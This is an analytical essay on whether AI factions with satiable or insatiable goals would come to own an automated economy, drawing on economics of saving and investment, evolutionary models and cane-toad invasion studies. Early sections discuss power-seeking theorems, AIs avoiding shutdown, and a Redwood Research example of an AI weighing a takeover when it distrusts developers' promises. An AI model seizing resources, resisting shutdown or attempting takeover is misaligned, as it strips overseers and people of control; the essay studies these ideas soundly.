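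Benson-Tilsen and Soares first proved that if the AI doesn't care about a region, and a plan to take resources from it fits with an otherwise best strategy, then at least one best strategy takes resources from the region. Other best strategies may leave it alone. To prove that every best strategy takes resources, they also had to assume that the extra resources make possible a strictly better outcome elsewhere than the AI could achieve without them. If the AI cares somewhat about the region, the improvement elsewhere must also outweigh any loss there.

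In their example, every region is a row of bits. The AI wants as many 1s as possible, and it can permanently destroy a bit to get the energy to flip another. If it doesn't care about one region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to flip, it will destroy all or all but one of that region's bits. If its goal is instead to have at least ten 1s in one particular row, and they are already there, no strictly better outcome exists, so the further condition fails. The AI could then destroy other bits or stop at once without harming its goal. The theorems therefore predict that a faction that already has enough will be indifferent to further resources. They also count only the final state, so the AI has no time preference and is perfectly patient by assumption.

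The AI in this model can't fail, though, because it knows exactly what its actions will do and nobody threatens its ten 1s. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that uncertainty would give even a satisfied AI a use for more resources. They imagine a superintelligent AI that only wants a particular car to be red. It could still spend energy making extra sure the car is red and building defences in case anyone ever tries to paint it blue. An AI with something to protect until the end of time might want to use the whole universe to guard against distant aliens.

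This gives satiable factions a motive to grow, but its strength depends on how quickly extra defence reduces the danger. If doubling the yearly spending on guards always halves the chance of losing the car, the remaining risk falls in the same way as the distance to Bliss when η = 2. A patient faction would then reinvest half of its output for ever.

With backups, by contrast, the risk falls very quickly. If each one fails independently one time in ten, ten of them all fail together only once in ten billion times, and an eleventh hardly matters. When risk falls this fast, under Ramsey's rule the faction saves the same amount every year however rich it becomes, so its reinvestment rate drops towards zero as it grows richer.

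The motive is strongest when safety depends on relative size. If a neighbour twice as large could take the city but one of equal size could not, the faction has to keep up with its neighbour's growth, even though it has no other use for what it builds. Satiable and insatiable factions may then reinvest at much the same rate, and the second premise of the selection argument would be false in this case.

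Danger can also discourage saving, depending on whether saving makes the faction safer. Ramsey considered wars and earthquakes the most serious thing his theory left out, because they destroy the savings themselves as well as the interest. If a faction can't reduce the danger, a 5% yearly chance of destruction has the same effect as adding 5 percentage points to its rate of time preference. At a return of 20%, the patient faction with η = 2 would then reinvest 37.5% instead of 50%.

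David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that arguments like Omohundro's establish much about what AIs will do. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates the claim that resources would help with many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue resources. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Claiming that agents will pursue resources to the point of permanently disempowering humanity goes further still.

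Thorstad makes similar objections to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Their theorems show that an AI will strip a region it cares little about, which he finds unsurprising. Designers could give the region where humans live a large weight, so that the AI would prefer to move resources into it. They could also give the AI a utility function with a ceiling, which would give it less reason to sacrifice one region for gains in another.

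Thorstad also examines a later theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. On their definition, most ways of assigning rewards in certain environments favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown, which leaves an agent with no options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources. Thorstad replies that designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the AI only counts sheep. Going there would then keep more options open. He argues that if an intelligent agent would recognise this as a trick, then counting options was never a good guide to its behaviour.

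Thorstad's doubts that the drive for resources is universal are reassuring on his own question, which is whether AIs are dangerous to humans. But they strengthen the selection argument, because the less common the drive is, the more a faction that has it stands out from its rivals.

His bank example is also weaker evidence about saving than about seizing power, because an agent whose scruples stop it from robbing others can still reinvest what it has produced itself. But he is right that usefulness alone does not determine how much an agent will pursue something, and none of these theorems gives a reinvestment rate.

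### One desire that never runs out

Yudkowsky and Soares argue more directly against expecting AIs to be satiable. People will fight for air when they run out, but they don't stockpile oxygen once they have enough. Most people also want some things without any clear limit, such as a better world, and someone with both kinds of desire is insatiable overall. They argue that the same is true of an AI with many complicated goals if even one of those goals can never be fully satisfied, which becomes more likely the messier its goals are.

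The saving formula supports the argument even when the faction's other desires are very weak. Suppose the one-city faction also likes cities in general, but gives this one millionth of the weight it gives to its own city. Once its own city has everything it can use, the faction's use of spare output depends only on this general liking. Multiplying a utility function by a millionth changes neither ρ nor η, so the faction reinvests its spare output exactly as if the general liking were its only goal. It reinvests nearly all of that output if it is patient about the weaker desire and the desire has no ceiling, but it may spend most of it at once if it is impatient.

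The minor desire's tiny weight does matter when growth puts the city at risk. Suppose that, before weighting, conquering a neighbour would satisfy the minor desire as much as the city satisfies the main one. The faction should then refuse any conquest that carries more than about a one-in-a-million chance of losing the city. It would build on empty land as eagerly as an insatiable faction but fight far less readily.

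Redwood Research describes a similar AI, in which 90% of the motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is ambitious. Once developers had satisfied the first part, the AI would act almost entirely on its ambitious motives. It would still be much more afraid of getting caught than a wholly ambitious AI, because it would have more to lose.

How much a satiable faction reinvests depends on trust. In Redwood's main example, an AI would not give up a guaranteed reward for any option with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it were only 90% sure that developers would keep their promise to satisfy it, it would consider a takeover with about an 89% chance of success. A satiable faction that doubts other factions' promises may similarly decide to rely on its own strength.

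Nobody has good evidence on how common such leftover desires would be in AI systems. When Redwood tried its procedure for discovering preferences that are easy to satisfy on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own, and Redwood was unsure how far to believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a broader claim about how planning works. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, they call the oxygen argument a simplification and predict that a mind that keeps pushing the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes a little and then stops. They base this forecast about what training will produce on their reading of past research rather than a particular experiment.

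An AI that stops when it has done enough might not keep others from going further. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a lazy superintelligence that finds it easiest to build a harder-working mind and hand over the job. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point about "satisficers", agents that accept any plan above a threshold. If this happened, a satiable faction could create an insatiable one without changing its own goal.

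The danger is real for an AI that only wants to finish a task and doesn't care what happens afterwards. A faction that wants its city to run well for ever has much more reason to be careful, because a helper with unlimited desires might one day want the city's steel for something else.

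## Which investors end up with the wealth?

Ramsey claimed without proof that patient families would end up rich and the others poor. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, built a model in which this happens. In the model, households differ in how heavily they discount the future. Each earns a wage and can save, but can't borrow against future wages. Returns to capital diminish, so the interest rate falls as the economy accumulates capital.

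Suppose one household has a time preference of 2% a year and another 3%. While the interest rate is above 3%, both want to save. Once it drops to 2.5%, the first keeps saving and the second starts spending what it owns. The economy settles only when the rate reaches 2%, and by then the second household has sold everything and lives on its wage. A much smaller gap in patience would have the same result, but more slowly. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that, in Ramsey's version of the model, every economy reaches this state from any starting point, and that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

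The strength of each household's appetite doesn't affect the final distribution of wealth. Once spending stops growing, g is zero, so the return a household requires, ρ + ηg, is just ρ. But in the model, every household always wants at least slightly more. A patient household with a true satiation point might stop saving while the interest rate was still 5%, and less patient households could then own the rest of the capital.

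In an economy of machines that build machines, the assumption most likely to fail is that the interest rate falls. Hayashi explains that if the rate stays constant, households divide into two classes. Those that are too impatient at that rate shrink towards zero or subsistence, and the others grow richer without limit. Shares still diverge within the richer class. At a return of 20% and η = 1, a faction with a time preference of 1% grows by 19% a year and one with 3% grows by 17%. The second keeps getting richer, but its size relative to the first halves about every 35 years.

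Bouché and Pakhnin prove in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that agents other than the most patient can sometimes keep some capital permanently if new agents continually enter the economy with no wealth.

### Investors who disagree about the future

Becker's households know what is coming, but real investors have to guess. Economists long assumed that investors who guess badly would lose wealth in the market. Lawrence Blume and David Easley began to examine this assumption in 1981, and their *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) illustrates it with a simple market.

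Every day, either event A or event B happens at random. Traders can buy claims that pay out if A happens and claims that pay out if B happens. Each trader spends a fixed fraction of its wealth on consumption and invests the rest, dividing it between the claims in proportion to how likely it thinks each event is. The price of a claim is then the average probability that traders assign to its event, weighted by their wealth.

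Suppose A and B are equally likely. One trader knows this and another thinks A has a 60% chance. Each day of A multiplies the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the other's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each day of B multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One day of each leaves the mistaken trader with 96% of its former relative wealth, and fifty of each leave it with about 13%. It could have kept pace by reinvesting about 2% more of its wealth every day than the other trader did.

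Patience can therefore make up for poor judgement. Blume and Easley express the exchange rate between the two as a survival index,

log β − I,

where β is the weight a trader gives to the next period's satisfaction relative to this period's, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses its whole share. Alvaro Sandroni had shown in 2000 that, among equally patient traders, only those who forecast accurately survive if at least one of them does. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that patience and beliefs alone determine survival in a broad class of economies.

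The proof compares the traders' marginal utilities. If one trader has a lower index than another, the ratio of its marginal utility to the other's rises without limit. Total resources are bounded, so the other trader's marginal utility can't fall to zero. The first trader's must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if its consumption falls to zero. The argument works for any utility function that keeps rising and whose marginal utility is infinite at zero consumption. So an investor with η = 2, whose satisfaction approaches a ceiling but never reaches it, survives just as well as an insatiable one.

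The result requires complete markets, in which investors can trade a claim on every possible event. Blume and Easley describe a market with only one asset, which doubles an investor's money every period. One investor knows this, and another is certain that the asset triples the money. The optimist saves more because it expects a higher return, and the realist has no way to bet against that belief. They start with equal wealth, but by the tenth period the realist has about 2.5% of their combined wealth.

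AI factions might well face incomplete markets, since it is hard to see who would enforce a contract that paid out if one faction won a war. In such markets, a faction that overestimates how much good its growth will do could outgrow a more accurate rival.

### A growing economy counts appetite against the satiable

Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied an economy that keeps growing, and there appetite matters as well. Yan's survival index, which Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, set out in full, is

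ρ + η(μ − σ²/2) + δ²/2.

This time the investor with the lowest index wins, and its share of consumption approaches 100%.

The first term, ρ, is time preference. In the second, η is how quickly marginal utility falls, as in the saving formula, and the bracket is the economy's typical long-run growth rate. That rate is lower than the average yearly rate, μ, because the volatility of growth, σ, reduces compound growth. For example, a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss averages zero but leaves an investor 25% poorer. In the last term, δ is the investor's error about the growth rate, divided by σ.

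When volatility is small, the index for an investor with accurate beliefs is the interest rate at which it would choose to increase its spending as fast as the economy grows. An investor willing to accept a lower rate lends to the others and gradually acquires a claim on their output. A high η raises the required rate, just as it lowers saving in the formula for s.

Suppose typical growth is 2% a year. A perfectly patient satiable investor with η = 2 has an index of 4%. An insatiable one with η = 1 and a time preference of 1% has an index of 3%, so it wins despite its impatience. If its time preference were 3%, its index would be 5% and it would lose. At 10% growth, the insatiable investor could have a time preference of almost 10% and still win.

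If growth stops, η no longer affects the outcome, and the more patient investor ends up with the wealth. If the economy shrinks, investors whose marginal utility falls quickly have the advantage. So in these models, satiable goals with a distant ceiling are a handicap only while total resources keep growing. A faction with such goals that survived until expansion reached its physical limits would no longer lose share for this reason.

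How much a wrong belief hurts an investor depends on volatility. If growth is 2% with a volatility of 5%, an investor who expects 3% has a δ of 0.2, which adds 2 percentage points to its index. With η = 1, its consumption relative to that of an otherwise identical investor with accurate beliefs halves about every 35 years. An error half as large has a quarter of the effect, so halving takes about 139 years. Yan found selection "excessively slow" when he put realistic numbers into the model, and even a slight difference in preferences could let a badly mistaken investor dominate. But errors about many assets add up, and Cvitanić and colleagues report a later extension of Yan's model in which this makes selection much faster.

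Investors who learn may avoid losing their whole share. Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, lets the size of an investor's error change over time and shows that the investor's share vanishes only if the squared errors add up without limit. If the errors shrink fast enough, the investor keeps a positive share for ever.

Other preferences can overturn Yan's ranking. In his model, η governs both dislike of risk and reluctance to let spending change over time. Majumdar describes work by Jaroslav Borovička that separates the two. There, a less accurate investor can dominate if its dislike of risk is stronger than its reluctance to let spending change. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) considers investors who judge their spending against what others spend. Normally the least risk-averse investor survives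 in a growing economy, but if investors care enough about the comparison, the most risk-averse one survives instead. Economic growth makes such an investor feel that it is falling behind, so it saves more. A satiable faction that measures its safety against its neighbours' strength might behave similarly.

### When wanting more leads to ruin

An investor can be patient, accurate and eager for more, and still lose everything. Suppose it can repeatedly bet any fraction f of its wealth at even money, and wins 60% of the time. In the long run its wealth grows per bet at a rate of

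0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f is 20%. The Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, gives this fraction.

| Fraction staked | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin | 0 |

An investor that maximises expected wealth bets everything every time. After ten bets, its expected wealth is 6.2 times what it started with, but it has a 99.4% chance of having nothing and only a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times its starting wealth.

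How much an investor wants to stake depends on η. With η = 0, every extra unit of wealth is worth as much as the last, so the investor stakes everything. With η = ½, it stakes about 38% of its wealth, which hardly grows. With η = 1, which is logarithmic utility, it stakes the Kelly fraction. With η = 2, its utility has a ceiling and it stakes about 10%. This last investor's wealth relative to the logarithmic investor's halves about every 140 bets, but it outgrows the two investors with lower η.

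An investor with logarithmic utility is insatiable but cautious, because losing everything would be infinitely bad. Repeated bets of this kind therefore favour an insatiable goal, but not the one that would take the most risk to gain more wealth.

Blume and Easley reached a similar conclusion about asset markets in 1992. A trader eventually owns everything if it has accurate beliefs, invests as a logarithmic investor would and saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as anyone else, provided nobody else follows an equally good rule. Attitudes to risk matter here but not in their 2006 paper, because the earlier paper compares fixed rules for saving and investing, while the later one lets each investor choose how much to save to suit its own preferences. A cautious investor can then make up for its smaller bets by saving more.

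Blume and Easley describe a related result for companies. In a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, firms that maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends almost certainly go bankrupt eventually, while firms with other policies have a chance of lasting for ever. Since the survivors can attract outside investment, hardly any of the firms left after a long time have been maximising profits.

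### One coin or a thousand

Staking everything is ruinous because all the investor's wealth depends on one coin. Suppose instead that a faction divides its wealth equally among a thousand copies of itself, and each stakes its share on a separate coin. About 600 win, so the total grows by about 20%. If the faction pools the winnings and divides them equally again, it can repeat this with hardly any risk.

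A logarithmic faction that cared about the total would also stake nearly everything here. Appetite would matter only if each copy cared about its own holding. Each copy with logarithmic utility would then stake 20% of its holding, and the total would grow by 4% a round, well below the 20% that reckless copies achieve.

The faction has to divide the winnings again after each round. If every copy keeps its own wealth and nobody replaces the losers, the thousand copies become about 600, then 360, and after fourteen rounds the expected number left is less than one. In a well-known paper, Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that reckless traders could thrive as a group, because a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley make essentially the same objection to that argument. They reply that it works only with an infinite number of traders, and that in any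 finite group the reckless traders' combined share eventually goes to zero.

Copies give no such protection if the same coin toss decides the outcome for all of them. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) gives an example about offspring that applies equally well to copies. A safe choice produces one successor. A risky choice produces an average of either four successors or a quarter of one, with equal probability, and the result is the same for everyone who takes the risk. If all play safe, numbers stay constant. If all take the risk, numbers typically don't grow either, because 4 × ¼ = 1. But if half do each, the population is multiplied by 2.5 in a good round and 0.625 in a bad one, so it typically grows by 25% a round. A faction exposed to shared risks can therefore gain by giving its copies different attitudes to risk.

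*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) uses the same reasoning to question whether rational investors survive. Because they are all rational, they choose the same well-diversified portfolio, and one unforeseen change can wipe them all out. Irrational investors who each put everything into a randomly chosen asset do worse in most periods, but some of them hold the right asset when the change comes. The argument depends on a shock large enough to destroy a diversified portfolio, which may be rare in stock markets. Such a shock is easier to imagine for a faction whose copies all run the same software and share its flaws.

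### How rich people save

People don't live or keep their fortunes intact long enough for us to test most of these theorems directly. But records of saving can show whether people reinvest less as they get richer, which we would expect if many of them were close to having enough.

*Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2019) used Norwegian government records of income and wealth. It found that richer households save about the same fraction of their income as poorer ones when gains in the value of assets they already own are left out. When those gains are included, saving rates rise with wealth, because richer households own more assets that go up in price and tend to keep them. Keeping an asset that has gained value has much the same effect on the growth of a fortune as selling it and reinvesting the money.

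So Norwegian households show no sign of slowing their saving as they get richer. This is only weak evidence that their goals are insatiable, because people who like saving are more likely to become rich, and some may keep their assets out of habit or to avoid tax. *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, from Microeconomic Insights, reports that households facing a higher wealth tax saved more, which suggests that some people save towards a target.

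Differences in returns may matter as much as differences in saving. Equitable Growth's *Wealthier individuals receive higher returns to wealth* describes a study of all Norwegian taxpayers from 2004 to 2015. Richer people earned higher returns, the differences persisted over time and across generations, and extra risk explained only part of them. An investor who starts rich can therefore gain a larger share of wealth without being thriftier or wanting more than others.

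### Who would own an automated economy?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) apply these ideas to a future in which machines can do all work. They begin with Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more and more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because, when machines need workers, extra machines lower the return on capital and raise wages, which limits how far saving by the rich can concentrate wealth. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a good substitute for labour in the United States.

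Full automation would remove this brake, and almost all income would go to the owners of the robots. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, might settle at a level like 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some people still saved more than others, inequality would keep rising.

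Trammell and Patel expect the world's wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, follow the Kelly rule most closely when they invest, and can best commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this way. They note that AI systems may find such commitments easier than people do. Wanting more without limit isn't on this list, and a satiable faction could meet every condition if it had some reason to keep saving.

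They also advise anyone who is not yet rich to take unusually large risks. Such a person will probably go bust, but has no other hope of catching up. In the coin example, a faction with 1% of all wealth that staked everything on each toss would have a 2.8% chance of winning seven times in a row. It would then have more than the other 99%, if that wealth had stood still. If dozens of small factions tried this with separate coins, the richest faction afterwards could easily be a reckless one that had been lucky. It would then have to become cautious to keep its lead.

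Critics have mostly attacked the essay's assumptions. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), questions whether labour's share of income would fall to zero and whether a tax on capital would be the only remedy if it did. The first point matters more for selection, because the gap between savers and spenders may stop growing if some essential work still needs people.

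In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the essay's assumptions, including a stable world in which people can pass on their wealth and a universe that continues to support humanity. He thinks these conditions are unlikely to all hold at once. Theories of saving do need secure property, because danger can discourage saving and savers may lose what they accumulate.

A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, will probably end up owning the capital. Rapid change would keep creating new kinds of capital, and the AIs would be the first to understand which were valuable, so the human share would fall to roughly zero. The commenter also objects that economists treat preferences as fixed, although culture keeps reshaping them. If AI factions do become the owners, the essay's reasoning about savers still applies, but to different savers.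 The objection about preferences is more damaging, because a faction that is patient today may not stay patient for the centuries that selection among investors can take.

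## What do evolutionary models and living populations show?

Selection among investors is slow compared with a human life, but children can inherit their parents' saving habits. If they do, one kind of saver can replace another over many generations. Several economists have asked how much saving natural selection would then favour, and they usually conclude that it is less than the maximum.

### Why selection can favour moderate saving

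Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, studied a population whose size depends on how well its members live. As Chu, Chien and Lee (2008) summarise the set-up in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, each person lives for one period and can invest in the next generation. People consume whatever they don't invest, and those who consume more raise more surviving children.

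Suppose family lines differ in how much they save. A line that saves too little has few tools and produces little food. A line that saves too much spends most of its output replacing worn-out tools and has little left to feed children. A line somewhere in between has more to eat per head than either in every generation, and its numbers grow. As the land fills up, everyone's food per head falls, until the best line has just enough to replace itself. The other lines then have too little and die out. Hansson and Stuart conclude that the population ends up as large as the environment can sustain, and that everyone left has the preferences that led to this outcome.

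Economists call the saving rate that gives the highest lasting consumption the golden rule. In Solow's model, it follows from the earlier formula for long-run output. People consume the fraction 1 − s of that output, so lasting consumption is proportional to

(1 − s) × s^(α/(1 − α)),

which is highest when s equals the capital share, α. With a capital share of one third, a community should save a third of its output. If it saves 60%, it produces about a third more than at the golden rule but consumes about a fifth less, because its larger stock of machines takes so much output to maintain.

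| Capital share | Golden-rule saving rate | Lasting consumption when saving 60%, relative to the golden rule | Lasting consumption when saving 90%, relative to the golden rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 33% | 80% | 25% |
| Four fifths | 80% | 63% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.1% | 72% |

Consuming even a fifth less is a large handicap under selection. If the number of surviving children is proportional to consumption, a line that saves 60% when it should save 33%, and so consumes a fifth less than the best line, will shrink relative to that line to about a tenth of its former size in ten generations.

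The table is much less reassuring about AI factions, because when the workers are themselves machines, the capital share approaches one and the golden-rule reinvestment rate approaches 100%. In the last row, a faction that reinvests only 60% ends up with almost nothing. If the capital share is exactly one, the golden rule gives no reason to reinvest less than everything.

Jason Collins, an economist who writes about evolution, points out a second difficulty in *Consumption and fitness* (2011). Hansson and Stuart's result depends on treating consumption as equivalent to reproductive success. This is reasonable for people who live close to hunger, since more food lets them raise more children. But when a one-city faction spends on its city, it produces no new factories or copies of itself. Selection in the model preserves consumption only because consumption increases reproduction, so it would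 not preserve spending on the city.

Some of the result survives in a crowded world. If a faction with fixed territory and a capital share of one third reinvests everything, it eventually owns as many machines as its land can support, but all its output goes into replacing them. A golden-rule faction with the same territory produces only 58% as much, but two thirds of that is free for other purposes, including defence. The faction that reinvests everything could fight a war only by letting its machines wear out. With a capital share of four fifths, the golden-rule faction's free output is only 8% of what the other faction produces, so restraint is a much smaller advantage.

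Collins also notes that the model assumes savings are safe from theft. If neighbours can take a family's tools, the thriftiest family may be the most attractive target.

Hansson and Stuart's model doesn't describe modern savers very well. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) points out that saving in rich Western countries is well below the golden rule, although Asian countries come closer. Hansson and Stuart also predicted that harsh environments would select for people who work and save more, and suggested this might be why regions with cold winters escaped Malthusian poverty first. There are many other possible explanations, and the model alone can't show that this one is right.

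### How patient would selection make us?

People who follow the golden rule act as if they gave every generation's wellbeing equal weight. Hansson and Stuart still derive a discount rate from their model, equal to the population's long-run growth rate. From European populations since 1500, they estimate this rate at between zero and a few per cent a year.

If a population doubles every generation, a child born now will have two descendants by the time the next generation is born. A parent who waits a generation must therefore have two children to leave as many descendants. *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* (Collins, 2013) quotes the biologist R. A. Fisher, who had noticed the resemblance to compound interest decades earlier and compared a child's birth to a loan of life.

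Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, added the effect of sexual reproduction. Suppose a mother can give up some food now so that her daughter has more when she reaches her mother's present age. The food helps each of them equally, since they receive it at the same age. But a gene that makes the mother generous has only a one-in-two chance of being in the daughter. The gene spreads only if the gift at least doubles in value over one generation. If a generation lasts T years and the population grows at a rate n, the yearly return at which selection is indifferent to the gift is

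(ln 2)/T + n.

In Taiwan in 1906, the generation time, T, was 28.9 years. Rogers set the population growth rate, n, to zero, because the human population grew extremely slowly until the last few centuries, and obtained a rate of 2.4% a year. He argued that interest rates should settle at about this level in the long run, and found that they roughly do.

Rogers also predicted that young adults would be especially impatient. In one of his calculations, a 20-year-old woman should discount benefits over the next five years by 5.9% a year, because these are among her most fertile years. Her average rate over twenty years is 3.2%, so she should value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 at about 53% of its face value. For delays of more than fifty years, people of every age should discount at about 2%.

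Later work casts doubt on the 2% figure. *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Robson and Szentes, 2008), a reply to Rogers's paper of the same title, points out that mothers have children at different ages. A 20-year-old can save for a newborn who will be 20 in twenty years, and a 30-year-old for one who will be 30 in thirty. For the savings to double, the first mother needs a return of 3.5% a year and the second needs 2.3%, so no single interest rate can satisfy both. Rogers also valued all offspring alike, although a child who inherits more has better prospects than its siblings. In Robson and Szentes's example, Rogers's method gives too little saving overall, and selection eliminates the particular gift he based his calculation on.

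Sexual reproduction may make people more patient. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) found that parents who share only half their genes with a child put more into their own survival and less into the child's. Those parents are then likely to live longer, which gives them more reason to wait.

This dispute would not apply to digital minds that copy themselves exactly. Rogers notes that the ln 2 term disappears when offspring are identical to their parents. In the simplest model of asexual reproduction, Robson and colleagues find that selection favours a discount rate equal to population growth plus mortality.

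A faction that copies itself at 20% a year and loses no copies would have a discount rate of 20%. In the saving formula, a faction with a time preference of 20% and a return of 20% would not reinvest at all. But the formula discounts enjoyment, whereas the evolutionary models discount offspring. A faction that can turn one copy into 1.2 copies within a year should refuse a project that would give it only 1.1, because it grows faster by refusing. A high discount rate on offspring is therefore no reason to spend anything on the city.

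People also seem more impatient than basic evolutionary models predict. If human numbers barely grew and about 2% of adults died each year, selection should have produced a discount rate of about 2%. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, suggest that rare catastrophes account for the difference. From the birth rates of the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, they estimate that a population in which nobody died before 45 would grow by about 5.5% a year. Ordinary deaths and a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 97% of the population would together be enough to cancel that growth. Such a disaster adds only about 1 percentage point to a person's yearly chance of dying, but it takes 3.5 points off the population's long-run growth, because growth compounds and one such loss wipes out many years of gains. The discount rate that selection favours then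 rises to about 5.5%.

Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that somewhat less than a million years ago the number of our ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000, which makes a disaster on this scale at least conceivable. But they chose the disaster rate in their calculation to close the gap, rather than measuring it. Collins, Baer and Weber review the whole field in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics* and conclude that evolutionary theory has given economists little help in deciding what rate of time preference to use.

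Whether selection acts on individuals or groups also matters. *A biological theory of social discounting* (Robson and Szentes, 2014) assumes that private saving evolves through competition between individuals and public saving through competition between groups. In its model, private capital has to earn at least 2 to 3 percentage points more than public capital. A faction whose members own resources separately might therefore turn down long-term projects that a faction with shared resources would accept, even if every member had the same goal.

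### What happens at an expanding edge

In 1935, people brought cane toads to north-eastern Australia to control insect pests. The toads spread west, and over 80 years their front sped up from about 15 to 60 kilometres a year. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that toads in the longest-colonised areas move less than 10 metres a night on average, while those at the front move more than 200. When other researchers raised the offspring of both groups in the same conditions, the difference persisted, so it isn't just a response to new surroundings.

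Hudson and colleagues scanned 55 cane toads from the two ends of the range. After adjusting for body size, they found that toads from the front had upper forelimb bones about 9% longer and lower hindlimb bones about 12.5% shorter. These proportions probably suit travelling by many quick hops better than making an occasional big leap to escape a predator. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, which combines 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 animals, reports that toads first began moving to a new shelter every day and only later started travelling further each night.

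The speed-up has two explanations. Fast toads may reach plentiful food before their competitors and so leave more offspring, which is ordinary natural selection. Or the fastest toads may end up together at the front, where they can mate only with each other. Biologists call this spatial sorting, and it works even if fast toads have no more offspring than slow ones.

Spatial sorting can make fast toads dominate the edge of their range without making them more common overall. Likewise, a pure expander could be the only type on a frontier while other types, behind the frontier, held most of the world's resources. Its share of the total would grow only if the frontier were large compared with what lay behind it.

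Two laboratory experiments separated evolution from other things that can speed up an invasion. The ecologists Brad Ochocki and Tom Miller let bean beetles spread along rows of connected dishes. In some rows they shuffled the beetles every generation, which kept the same number in each dish but broke up the groups of fast ones. After ten generations, the beetles in the unshuffled rows had spread 8.9% further, and the distance they spread varied much more from row to row.

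Jennifer Williams and colleagues ran a similar experiment with thale cress, a small weed. They compared populations that could evolve with ones in which they restored the original mix of genetic types every generation. After six generations, the evolving plants had spread 11% further across continuous ground and 200% further across patches of soil separated by wide gaps that only the best dispersers could cross.

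Families on a settlement frontier provide some evidence about humans. Moreau, Bhérer and colleagues (2011), in *Deep human genealogies reveal a selective advantage*, traced the ancestry of more than a million people in Quebec between 1686 and 1960. Most of the present population of the Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean region descends from people who lived on or near the advancing front of settlement. These ancestors contributed significantly more descendants than those who stayed in the older settlements, probably because women on the front had about 20% more children who grew up to marry. If that advantage lasted five generations, it would multiply a family's relative numbers by about 2.5.

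The anthropologist Adam Van Arsdale, in *Better to be on the leading edge*, doubts that this would apply to all human expansions. He finds such an increase in women's fertility harder to imagine among hunter-gatherers with scarcer resources than among farmers. The Quebec records also don't show that frontier families wanted more than other families did. Whatever they wanted, they had land on which to raise larger families.

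### The price of growing fast

Spreading quickly seems to harm cane toads' spines. In 2007, researchers reported that toads at the invasion front had unusually high rates of spinal arthritis. A second team then examined more than 2,400 toads from 25 sites and attributed the disease to hot climates instead. *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal* (Brown, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019), the two teams' eventual joint reanalysis of the data, found that both had been partly right. Arthritis was more common in the tropics, in larger toads, and wherever the front had been moving quickly when the toads arrived. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if constant travel strained the toads' backs.

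Faster dispersal also means fewer offspring. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads caught at one site during the three years after the front arrived. Toads with longer legs and narrower heads, which help them travel, had smaller reproductive organs. Over the three years, less mobile toads that put more into reproduction made up a growing share of the population, even though the faster type had reached the site first.

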